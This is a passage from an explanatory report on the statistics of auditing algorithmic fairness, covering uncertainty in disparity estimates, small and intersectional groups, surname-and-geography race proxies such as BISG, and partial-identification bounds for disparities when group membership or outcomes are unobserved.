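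Impact ratios are uncertain too. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, derived a confidence interval for the ratio and applied it to a well-known German credit dataset. The ratio by applicants' origin was 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could lie on either side of the threshold. They also tested a simple correction on the Adult census data by preventing the model from using sex and origin. The impact ratio for women moved from 0.25 (interval 0.21 to 0.30) to 0.27 (0.23 to 0.31). Chance could explain that small change, but not the large disparity that remained.

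### Why summaries of disparity come out too high

When an auditor compares two named groups, chance error pushes the estimated difference up as often as down. With many groups, auditors often report a single summary, such as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that such summaries are statistically biased upward. They examined six summaries, including those that Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkits calculate.

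If a model is truly 90% accurate for each of ten groups, the real gap between them is zero. But when an auditor tests 50 people from each group, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the highest and lowest will differ by chance. For ten independent estimates with roughly normal errors, they are on average 3.08 standard errors apart, or about 13 points. The auditor would typically see about 96% for one group and 83% for another. With 5,000 people in each group, the expected gap would be 1.3 points.

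For the variance across groups, the size of the error has an exact formula. Let *Y<sub>k</sub>* be the measured accuracy of group *k*, *μ<sub>k</sub>* its true accuracy and *σ<sub>k</sub>*² the square of its standard error. With *K* groups, the measured variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k - \bar Y)^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(\sum_k Y_k^2 - K\bar Y^2\right).$$

The expected square of any random quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. So the average value of *Y<sub>k</sub>*² is *μ<sub>k</sub>*² + *σ<sub>k</sub>*², and if the groups are independent,

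$$E[\bar Y^2] = \bar\mu^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

Substituting both into the formula for *V* gives

$$E[V] = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

On average, the measured variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so it is too high. In the ten-group example, the true variance is zero and the average sampling variance is 0.0018, which looks like a real standard deviation of about four percentage points.

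In simulations, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equally sized groups. All six summaries overstated the disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model that is equally fair by age and by language could therefore look less fair by language just because there are more languages than age bands. A developer might then make the model less accurate while trying to remove a disparity that does not exist.

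### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Using the formula, an auditor can correct *V* by subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance. Statisticians have used this estimator since the 1950s, usually setting negative results to zero. It gives a good single estimate, but an auditor also needs an interval around it.

A common way to get one is the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as the interval. The trouble is that the original data already contain chance error, and each new draw adds more. If a group's measured accuracy is 94% by luck, the redrawn samples scatter around 94% and not around the true 90%. For a group of *n* people, the variance of a redrawn rate *Y*\* is

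$$\text{Var}(Y^*) = \frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n} - \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2},$$

almost twice the original sampling variance. Subtracting the sampling variance once leaves nearly half of the noise in place. The double-corrected estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts the full amount from each redrawn sample, using *Y*\* in place of the unknown *μ*.

They tested the intervals on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

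| | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model was equally accurate for everyone, both of the simpler methods reported a disparity every time.

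The correction also changed a conclusion on the Adult data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals for both race and age excluded zero, which suggested a definite disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This does not establish that the model is fair, since only about 15 people in the test data were over 85 and most of them probably had low incomes. It also does not affect the gap that Chen and colleagues found between men and women in the same dataset, since they compared two large groups.

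### Intersections of attributes

Combining attributes inevitably produces small groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and each further one doubles the number. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, counted 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. If 100,000 people were spread evenly across those groups, each would have about 39 members.

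Real populations don't divide evenly into subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. A different decision for one of those six would change the group's selection rate by about 17 percentage points.

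Auditors can't safely skip the intersections. In the earlier hiring example, every comparison by race or by sex showed equal selection rates, yet the employer hired Black women at three fifths the rate of white women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this pattern fairness gerrymandering and found similar cases in models that standard methods had produced from real data. They proposed a test that covers every group *g* in a large family:

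$$\alpha(g) \times \beta(g) \le \gamma.$$

Here *α* is the group's share of the population, *β* is the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate, and *γ* is the tolerance. For false positive rates, *α* is the share of the population that is in the group and has a negative true outcome.

Weighting each group's gap by the group's size makes the statistics manageable. Although *d* yes-or-no attributes define 2<sup>*d*</sup> groups, the sample needed to estimate all the weighted gaps to within *ε* grows only in proportion to *d*/*ε*². But for a group that makes up a fraction *α* of the population, an error of *ε* in the weighted gap is an error of *ε*/*α* in the gap itself. If *ε* is 0.01 and a group makes up 2% of the population, the estimate of its actual gap could be off by 50 percentage points.

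Finding the worst-treated group is a separate problem, because checking every group takes too long. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a standard learning task, predicting the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. If a simple rule predicts the decisions better than always guessing the more common one, it divides people into two groups that the system treats differently. The task is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often solve it in practice. The researchers used fast regression methods to audit and correct models on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

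Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting gaps by group size lowers the standard of fairness for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even a 100-point gap passes. The weighting may also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the auditor collects more records from the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.05, the same model would pass before the extra data and fail after it. Kearns and colleagues consider some allowance for group size statistically necessary, and they are right that nobody can estimate a gap for people who barely appear in the sample. But a pass for a very small group doesn't show that its gap is small.

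In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) tried to estimate disparities for combinations of attributes from single attributes, which are easier to measure. If the attributes are independent, both in the whole population and among people who receive the same decision, multiplying the single-attribute ratios gives the ratio for the combination. Suppose a lender approves women at 0.9 times the rate of men and Black applicants at 0.85 times the rate of white applicants. The estimated approval rate for Black women is then 0.77 times the rate for white men, which is below four fifths even though both single-attribute ratios are above it.

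The conditions almost never hold exactly. For a yes-or-no decision, they require that at most one of the attributes has any relationship with the decision, so the product is only an approximation. In the gerrymandered hiring example it gives a ratio of 1, when the true ratio is 0.6. To allow for this, Molina and Loiseau add a margin to the logarithm of the combined ratio:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

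The quantity *s*\* measures how far the attributes are from independence, and *δ* is the share of comparisons between people for which the limit may fail. An auditor can estimate *s*\* from the whole sample without needing many people in every group. But the margin grows quickly. If *δ* and *s*\* are both 0.1, the margin multiplies the largest possible ratio by about 2.4.

Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 2.46 million US census records. Even in a dataset that large, some combinations of attributes had nobody in them, so the researchers had to choose sets of eight attributes for which every combination occurred. The approximation was reasonably close to the truth on average, but the upper limits were loose, and the researchers concede that these limits are not very effective.

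### Intervals and tests for small groups

Test sets for language systems are often small because someone has to label the protected attribute by hand. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how large they should be using Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value at any sample size. With two equally common groups and an observed accuracy gap of *δ*, the 95% interval excludes zero when

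$$n > \frac{3.69\left(2\sigma^2 + \frac{4}{3}\delta\right)}{\delta^2},$$

where *σ*² is the variance of one example's contribution to the estimated gap. For a five-point gap the answer was 11,903 examples. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing whether a system links pronouns to jobs by gender stereotype, had 3,160. At that size, only an observed gap of at least 9.75 points would count as evidence of bias.

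These figures are worst cases. Ethayarajh set *σ*² to its maximum of 4, which occurs only if the system gets every sentence wrong. For a system with a 20% error rate, *σ*² is about 0.8 and the formula gives roughly 2,450 examples, fewer than WinoBias has. The inequality is also conservative. When he tested his 95% intervals on a language dataset with a known answer, the intervals contained that answer every time, even with 100 examples. But the formula takes the observed gap as given. If the true gap is five points, about half of all samples will show a smaller gap, so reliable detection takes more data than the formula implies.

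The choice of test can also depend on the size of the group. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare a group's selection rate with that of everyone else. If there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap between the rates by its standard error. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, updates how plausible each is using the observed counts, and then draws many possible values of the gap. If the middle 95% of those values excludes zero, they report a disparity.

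Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for even the refusal of all of them to be significant. Thirty-five refusals in a row would happen by chance with probability 0.9<sup>35</sup>, or 2.5%, which is the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in one direction. Ferrara and colleagues call the range below this size the "no-power" zone.

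### False alarms and missed harms

Ferrara and colleagues compared their tests with a fixed rule that flags any gap above ten points, using models trained on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. In some small groups, the fixed rule flagged a gap even though the interval for that gap included zero. This happened in about half of the splits for one COMPAS group. The rule also missed a gap in one large group in the Adult data that was below ten points but too consistent to be chance.

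Confidence intervals can also show which verdicts are fragile. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited the same models on the same records while changing how computers carried out the calculations. In the main analysis, 17 of 60 pass-fail verdicts had a confidence interval that contained the pass mark. Cheaper, less precise ways of running the models changed six of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43.

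A significance test with low power still misses harms, and power varies widely between methods. *FairTree* (2026) reports simulations with two groups and between 100 and 1,000 people. SliceLine, an existing search tool, detected nothing at its default setting, although most of the simulated conditions contained a real difference. With 500 people, a fluctuation test still had high power when the minority share was 20%, while a permutation test had little power at any minority share. Testing many groups also brings back false alarms. At the 5% level, tests of 100 fairly treated groups would flag about five of them.

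How to trade these errors off depends partly on who carries the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who presumes that a model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes the reverse. Suppose the standard is 80% accuracy and a model gets 42 of 50 people in a group right, or 84%. Their formula gives a range of about 75% to 93%. The optimist would pass the model because part of the range is above 80%, and the pessimist would fail it because part is below. With 1,000 people and the same accuracy, the range would narrow to 82% to 86%, and both would pass it. The pessimist's rule therefore gives a developer a reason to collect more data, while the optimist's rule may give a reason not to.

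### Dropping small groups or pooling them

Auditors often exclude small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". In an experiment on the Adult data, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 test records per group, which left many intersectional groups without results. Excluding small groups prevents false alarms, but the audit will then miss any harm to them. Merging can also hide harm if a model works well for one part of the merged category and badly for another.

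Pooling keeps every group and uses data from similar ones to help estimate its results. For the six Hispanic women over 80, an auditor can also use the results for other Hispanic women and other women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression that predicts each group's performance from its attributes and their combinations, with a penalty that keeps the effects of combinations small unless the data support larger ones. Their estimates were considerably more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for small groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* instead generates synthetic test records. Its estimates were closer to the true values than those from the available test data alone, and they identified the same poorly served groups.

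The gain in accuracy comes at a price, which the standard breakdown of error makes clear:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{statistical bias})^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose a model is 70% accurate for a group of 25 people and 85% accurate for similar groups. An estimate from the 25 people alone is right on average, with a typical error of 9.2 points. A pooled estimate halfway between their result and 85% has a slightly smaller typical error, 8.8 points, but it averages 77.5% and so hides half of the group's 15-point shortfall. Pooling works well for estimating many groups at once, but it is poor at finding the one group that a system treats differently from the rest. Reporting the pooled estimate next to the group's own result and its uncertainty interval would let readers see when the two estimates differ.

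### What a larger sample leaves in place

The main objection to the statistical view is that more data reduces an estimate's variance but not its bias. In the earlier example of a survey that misses people whom a bank treated badly, the true gap in approval rates between two groups of creditworthy applicants might be five percentage points while the estimate averages two. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval is wide enough to contain the true gap about 92% of the time. With 10,000 in each group, the interval is much narrower and contains the true gap in less than one in a thousand samples.

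Survey weights, which adjust a sample to match the population, can correct some errors of this kind if the auditor knows who is missing. Other errors come from testing the wrong version of a system. In one of Zhang and Chu's audits, a language model predicted whether people had jobs. A cheaper way of running the model raised the share of people it classified as employed from 45% to 54%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model now passed a test with a five-point tolerance. When they adjusted the cutoff so that the model classified the original number of people as employed, it failed again. Testing more people on the original version would not have revealed the change.

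*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) identifies two further problems that persist even in large samples. A gap may reflect legitimate differences between applicants, and equal outcomes may hide unequal reasons for the decisions. Errors in the records also persist. For example, if an auditor has to guess applicants' race from their surnames, wrong guesses can distort the estimated disparity however many applicants there are.

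## The view that it can only be bounded: unknown group membership

Many econometricians and outside auditors doubt that statistics can always determine the exact size of a disparity. If the data lack key information, often who belongs to which group, they support only a range of values, however many records of the same kind an auditor collects.

### Why organisations lack the data

In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are an exception and must request this kind of information for monitoring. Many small-business lenders must also record the race, ethnicity and sex of a firm's owners. For a credit card or car loan, a lender may ask as part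 of a self-test of its compliance, but it must tell applicants that they don't have to answer.

Health plans also lack race data on most of their members. Kallus, Mao and Zhou attribute this to the cost of collecting the data and to people's fear of discrimination (*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, 2019).

US lenders now have less legal reason to look for disparities. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule published in April 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

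The European Union has moved towards allowing more measurement. Its data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and now in force, added Article 4a on detecting bias to the EU's AI Act, among other changes. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only as far as strictly necessary and with safeguards, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective.

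The 2024 act already gave providers of high-risk systems a similar permission. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the amendment extended it to other providers and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for the "strictly necessary" test to be kept, according to the National Law Review. The article allows organisations to use sensitive data they can obtain, but it does not require anyone to disclose their ethnicity.

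### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Auditors who have no record of race usually use a proxy, an observed variable that stands in for the missing one. The best-known US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities in care. It combines two sets of census figures.

The first gives the racial breakdown of people with each common surname, *P*(*r* | *s*), where *r* is a racial group and *s* a surname. The second gives the share of each group's national population that lives in a particular area *g*, or *P*(*g* | *r*). For each group, BISG multiplies the two to get a weight *w<sub>r</sub>*, then divides it by the sum of the weights for all groups, so that the results add up to 1:

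$$w_r = P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r), \qquad P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a person has a surname whose holders are 70% white and 30% Black, and lives in an area that is home to one in 10,000 white Americans and five in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.7 × 1 to 0.3 × 5, or 0.7 to 1.5. The person therefore has a 68% probability of being Black, compared with 30% based on the surname alone.

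The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and location are independent:

$$P(g \mid r, s) = P(g \mid r).$$

Surname and location are often related even among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives share surnames and may live near each other. The census categories are also broad. Americans of Chinese and of Indian descent both count as Asian, but they tend to have different surnames and may live in different places.

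Regulators have relied on the method in large cases. The CFPB used BISG to investigate Ally Bank's car loans, and the investigation led to a $98 million settlement in 2013. Similar cases against other car lenders followed. Critics objected that the estimates were too unreliable to support such penalties, and Republican staff in the House of Representatives called them "junk science". Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered tests that would also allow inferred race.

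### Why the estimated disparity is wrong

BISG produces probabilities of group membership, which an analyst must then use to estimate a disparity. One option is to count anyone whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, as a member of the group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed that the resulting estimate can be badly wrong.

In their first example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows people's neighbourhoods but not their groups assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B, and so reports a gap of 100 points.

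In the second example, the lender favours group B by 10 points within each neighbourhood but still approves far more people in the rich one. The true gap is 10 points in favour of group A, and the threshold method estimates it at 46.

Chen and colleagues proposed weighting instead. A person with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the right answer, 40 points, in the first example. In the second it gives about 18, which is closer than 46 but still too high. They also worked out the error exactly. With two groups and a very large sample, it comes to

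$$\text{weighted gap} - \text{true gap} = -\frac{E[\text{Cov}(\mathbf{1}_A, \hat Y \mid Z)]}{\Pr(A)\Pr(B)},$$

where *Z* stands for the proxies, *Ŷ* is the decision and **1**<sub>A</sub> is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive when, among people with the same proxies, the lender approves members of A more often than members of B.

The weighted gap is correct if race and approval are unrelated among people who share a surname and an area. If the lender favours group A among those people, the weighted gap is too small. The method can detect a disparity that follows names and neighbourhoods, but it attributes none of the difference in outcome between two neighbours called Smith to race. If a car dealer met both of them and charged the Black customer more, the method would miss part of that disparity.

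Chen and colleagues used location as the only proxy for race in public mortgage records that include applicants' actual race. Using a threshold generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold chosen, while weighting tended to understate it.

### What proxy race does to a regression

Regulators and lenders often use regression, so that they can adjust for legitimate factors before comparing groups. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when an analyst gives each person the most probable race and uses it in a regression as if it were the real one. If *β<sub>k</sub>* is the true effect for group *k*, the average estimate for group *j* is

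$$E[\tilde\beta_j] = \frac{\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k}{\tilde n_j}.$$

Here *n<sub>k→j</sub>* is the number of people from group *k* whom the proxy assigns to group *j*, and *ñ<sub>j</sub>* is the total number it assigns to *j*. The estimate therefore mixes the effects for all the groups whose members are assigned to *j*.

They tested this on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. The proxy was a version of BISG that also uses first names. The table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month.

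| | Self-reported race | Blending alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The counts explain the second column. Of the people the proxy labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black and 22% as white. Averaging their effects gives a premium $2.08 above the true white level. The people labelled white included about 140,000 Black voters, who, together with the other errors, raised that group's average by $0.37. The difference between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71, well below the true $2.66.

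But the full proxy regression gave $3.42, which is too high. Xin and colleagues found that the proxy's mistakes varied with the racial makeup of the ZIP code and remained correlated with the part of the premium that race did not explain. As in the neighbourhood example above, the proxy is more likely to label a white voter as "Black" if they live in a mostly Black area with high premiums, which adds a high premium to that group.

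The proxy still overstated the gap for Black voters after adjusting for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of the ZIP code. The adjusted gap was $2.27 with the proxy and $1.74 with self-reported race. Location probably matters more in this study than it would in many audits, because the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex. But in the same data, the proxy overstated the unadjusted gap for Black voters and understated it for Hispanic voters, so an auditor cannot apply one standard correction.

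### What the data can settle

Kallus and colleagues asked whether any method could do better without further assumptions. An auditor typically has two datasets. The lender's records contain decisions and proxies, and the census contains proxies and race. Neither contains both decisions and race, so the auditor can't directly observe how decisions vary with race.

Suppose two areas have 100 people each. In the first, 90 people belong to group A, and the lender approves 70 of the 100. In the second, 90 belong to group B, and the lender approves 50 of the 100. For the first area, the auditor knows the total in each group and the total approved and denied, but not how many people in each group were approved or denied.

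| First area | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 to 70 | 0 to 10 | 70 |
| Refused | 20 to 30 | 0 to 10 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The ranges follow from the group sizes. The first area has only ten members of group B, so at least 60 of the 70 approvals, and possibly all 70, went to group A. The second area has ten members of group A, so they received between zero and ten of the 50 approvals.

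The gap is largest if the lender refused all ten members of group B in the first area and approved all ten members of group A in the second. Group A then has 80 approvals out of 100 and group B has 40, a gap of 40 points. The gap is smallest if the lender did the opposite, which gives both groups 60 approvals and a gap of zero. A weighted estimate would give a gap of 16 points (68% minus 52%), and a threshold would give 20 points (70% minus 50%). Both estimates fit the data, but so does any other gap from 0 to 40 points.

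The general proof has the same structure. For each value *z* of the proxies, let *p<sub>z</sub>* be the share of people in group A and *q<sub>z</sub>* the share approved. Then the share who are both in group A and approved has to satisfy

$$\max(0,\; p_z + q_z - 1) \;\le\; \Pr(A, \hat Y = 1 \mid z) \;\le\; \min(p_z, q_z).$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, a standard result about how two separate distributions limit their joint distribution. The auditor averages the lower limits over all values of *z* to get the fewest approvals that group A could have received, and averages the upper limits to get the most. Group B received the rest of the known total, so the auditor can then calculate the lowest and highest possible gaps.

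Kallus and colleagues proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that for every disparity within them, some population would have produced the same two datasets. Narrowing the interval therefore requires new information or an assumption. They proved similar results for disparities in true positive rates and other error rates. With more than two groups, they find the possible combinations of disparities by numerical optimisation.

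The data determine a single value only if either race or the outcome is certain for practically every combination of proxies. But better proxies narrow the bounds. If the areas in the example were 99% group A and 99% group B, with the same approval rates, the gap would lie between 18 and 22 points. Approval rates near 0% or 100% also narrow the bounds. If the areas were 90% group A and 90% group B but the lender approved 98% of people in the first and 2% in the second, the gap would lie between 76 and 84 points.

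### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on two datasets that included people's race, so they could check the results. The first contained 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They hid the applicants' race and used county, income or both as proxies.

All the bounds contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. Sampling error was small compared with their width, so a larger sample would hardly have helped. County was a better proxy than income, and adding income to it made little difference. When income was the only proxy, the researchers also tried assuming that the relationship between race and approval changes smoothly with income. This narrowed the bounds enough to suggest that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate, but the size of any gap remained very uncertain.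 The mortgage records do not include surnames, which predict race well for some groups, so bounds from BISG itself would probably be narrower.

The second dataset covered 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies greatly between people. The researchers built an algorithm that recommended a high or low weekly dose and compared its true positive rate across races. This rate is the share of patients needing a high dose whom the algorithm correctly identified. As proxies for race, the researchers used two genes, the patient's other medications, or both.

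Here the bounds were much more informative, because the genes predict both race and the right dose. With genes alone, the researchers could tell that the algorithm correctly identified the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others. With genes and medications, they could also tell that it did so more often in Black patients than in everyone else. Even then, when they compared only Black and white patients, they could not tell which group it worked better for. Few lenders or employers will have a proxy as good as these genes.

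### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

Some statisticians reply that an interval from 0 to 40 points leaves out what analysts reasonably believe. McCartan and colleagues propose a different assumption in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023). Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), takes BISG probabilities as input and assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, in the same place, with the same other recorded characteristics. Unlike the weighted estimate, it allows race to affect the outcome among people with the same proxies.

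Suppose the 200 people in the example all live in one area, and the two sets of 100 differ by surname instead. If *a* and *b* are the approval rates for groups A and B, BIRDiE's assumption means that the same two rates apply whatever the surname:

$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0.7, \qquad 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.5.$$

The solution is *a* = 72.5% and *b* = 47.5%, a gap of 25 points, compared with 16 in the weighted estimate. Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, so the choice between them depends on which is more plausible. *ℓBISG* (2026), a study of race prediction that uses voter files from Florida and North Carolina, describes BIRDiE's assumption as often more credible.

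The assumption can fail if an employer reacts to the name itself and treats a Black applicant with a distinctive surname worse than one called Miller. Surnames can also reflect differences within a racial category, such as how recently a family immigrated, which may be related to income. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers a simpler version in which both surname and location must be unrelated to approval once race is known. Location is the more doubtful of the two, so the paper also tests race probabilities based on surnames alone, which predict race less well but require a weaker assumption.

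Elzayn and colleagues, who studied racial disparities in US tax audits, also used bounds, but narrowed them by assuming only the direction of certain relationships. In the two-area example, an analyst might assume that the lender approves members of group A at least as often as their neighbours in group B. The true gap then cannot be below the weighted estimate of 16 points. If the analyst also assumes that, within each group, the lender approves people in the first area at least as often as people in the second, the gap cannot be above 25 points. Together, these assumptions narrow the bounds from 0–40 points to 16–25.

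That is a large gain from two assumptions that sound mild, but the first concerns what an auditor is trying to find out. It fails in Chen and colleagues' second example, where the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood and the weighted gap is 18 points, above the true gap of 10. An analyst who knows the real race of even a modest number of people can check whether such an assumption is plausible for them.

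### Measurement at LinkedIn and Meta

LinkedIn has race data for about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe how the company measures disparities for the rest. They first tried to correct the survey for differences between people who answered and people who did not. The corrected results showed the right direction for the disparities, but their size was hard to get right.

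The system now in use combines BISG probabilities with the survey answers and calculates weighted averages. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the results of the AI system under test. They match their records through encrypted member IDs. The first team then uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, to calculate the averages without reading the results. The second team can decrypt only the totals for each group, and both teams delete the data on individual members.

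Osoba and colleagues report two tests of ranking systems. In the first, they checked whether a system that ranks members placed people from historically marginalised groups too low. They combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and found no statistically significant evidence that the system ranked them too low. In the second, they checked whether a recommendation system served members of some groups worse than others, and the confidence intervals for all groups overlapped.

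These results make a large disparity that follows surnames and ZIP codes less likely, but they do not establish equal treatment. As Osoba and colleagues acknowledge, the intervals include sampling error but not errors in BISG. Members whose names and addresses are weak predictors of their race count almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured gaps towards zero. Requiring that intervals not overlap is also strict, because for two independent and equally precise estimates the gap must be about 40% larger than an ordinary significance test requires.

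The company also checked the calculation on artificial data with known gaps. The encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the right answers, which shows that the encryption does not distort the arithmetic. This check does not test the proxy, because the researchers had made race unrelated to outcomes in the artificial data, and the weighted estimate is accurate in that case.

Meta uses BISG in its Variance Reduction System, which measures fairness in the delivery of advertisements on its platforms. According to Osoba and colleagues, the system relies on outside organisations for part of the process and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's data from them. The noise makes small differences harder to detect but averages out in large audiences, whereas error caused by the proxy remains. Like LinkedIn's measurements, Meta's therefore cannot establish the exact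 size of a racial disparity without an assumption about people who share a name and an area.

### Privacy against measurement

Once an organisation has the data, protecting privacy reduces accuracy less than one might expect. LinkedIn's encryption made the system much harder to build and test but hardly changed the results. Its protection for survey answers does make the data less accurate, because the company randomly changes about 5% of the answers before using them so that no record reveals for certain what a member said.

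Random changes to group labels matter most for small groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 respondents are Native American. About 95 of them keep that label, but about 104 other people receive it by chance, so more than half of the people with the label are not Native American. An analyst who knows how often labels are changed can correct the totals, though the estimate for the group becomes less precise.

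An organisation loses much more accuracy when it does not ask people for their group at all. In the two-area example, even unlimited proxy data would show only that the gap is between 0 and 40 points. A random sample of 500 people from each group who stated their real group would give an estimate to within about six points. A lender could ask for that information in a self-test, and Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold it and return only the results. A random sample is hard to get when people can refuse, because those the organisation has treated worst may be the least likely to answer.

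Bounds can help an organisation decide whether it needs to ask people their race. If the proxies show a clear disparity under any assumption, as the genes did for Asian patients, collecting data on race just to establish that the disparity exists would be hard to justify. If the interval includes both zero and a large gap, the proxies cannot be used to tell whether the disparity is large or absent. In the EU, that would support a provider's case under Article 4a that other data are not effective and it needs the sensitive data.

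## The view that it can only be bounded: missing or mislabelled outcomes

An auditor who knows everyone's race still needs to know what the right decision about each person would have been. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A hospital may record what a patient's care cost instead of how ill the patient was. Econometricians handle these gaps much as they handle missing data on race, by calculating which disparities are consistent with the records.

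### Selective labels

Lending and bail records have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be recorded. A bank sees whether people repay only if it approved their loans. A judge setting bail wants to predict who would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released, but defendants in jail have little opportunity to do either. The people with missing outcomes also differ from the rest, because the bank and the judge were trying to identify the risky ones.

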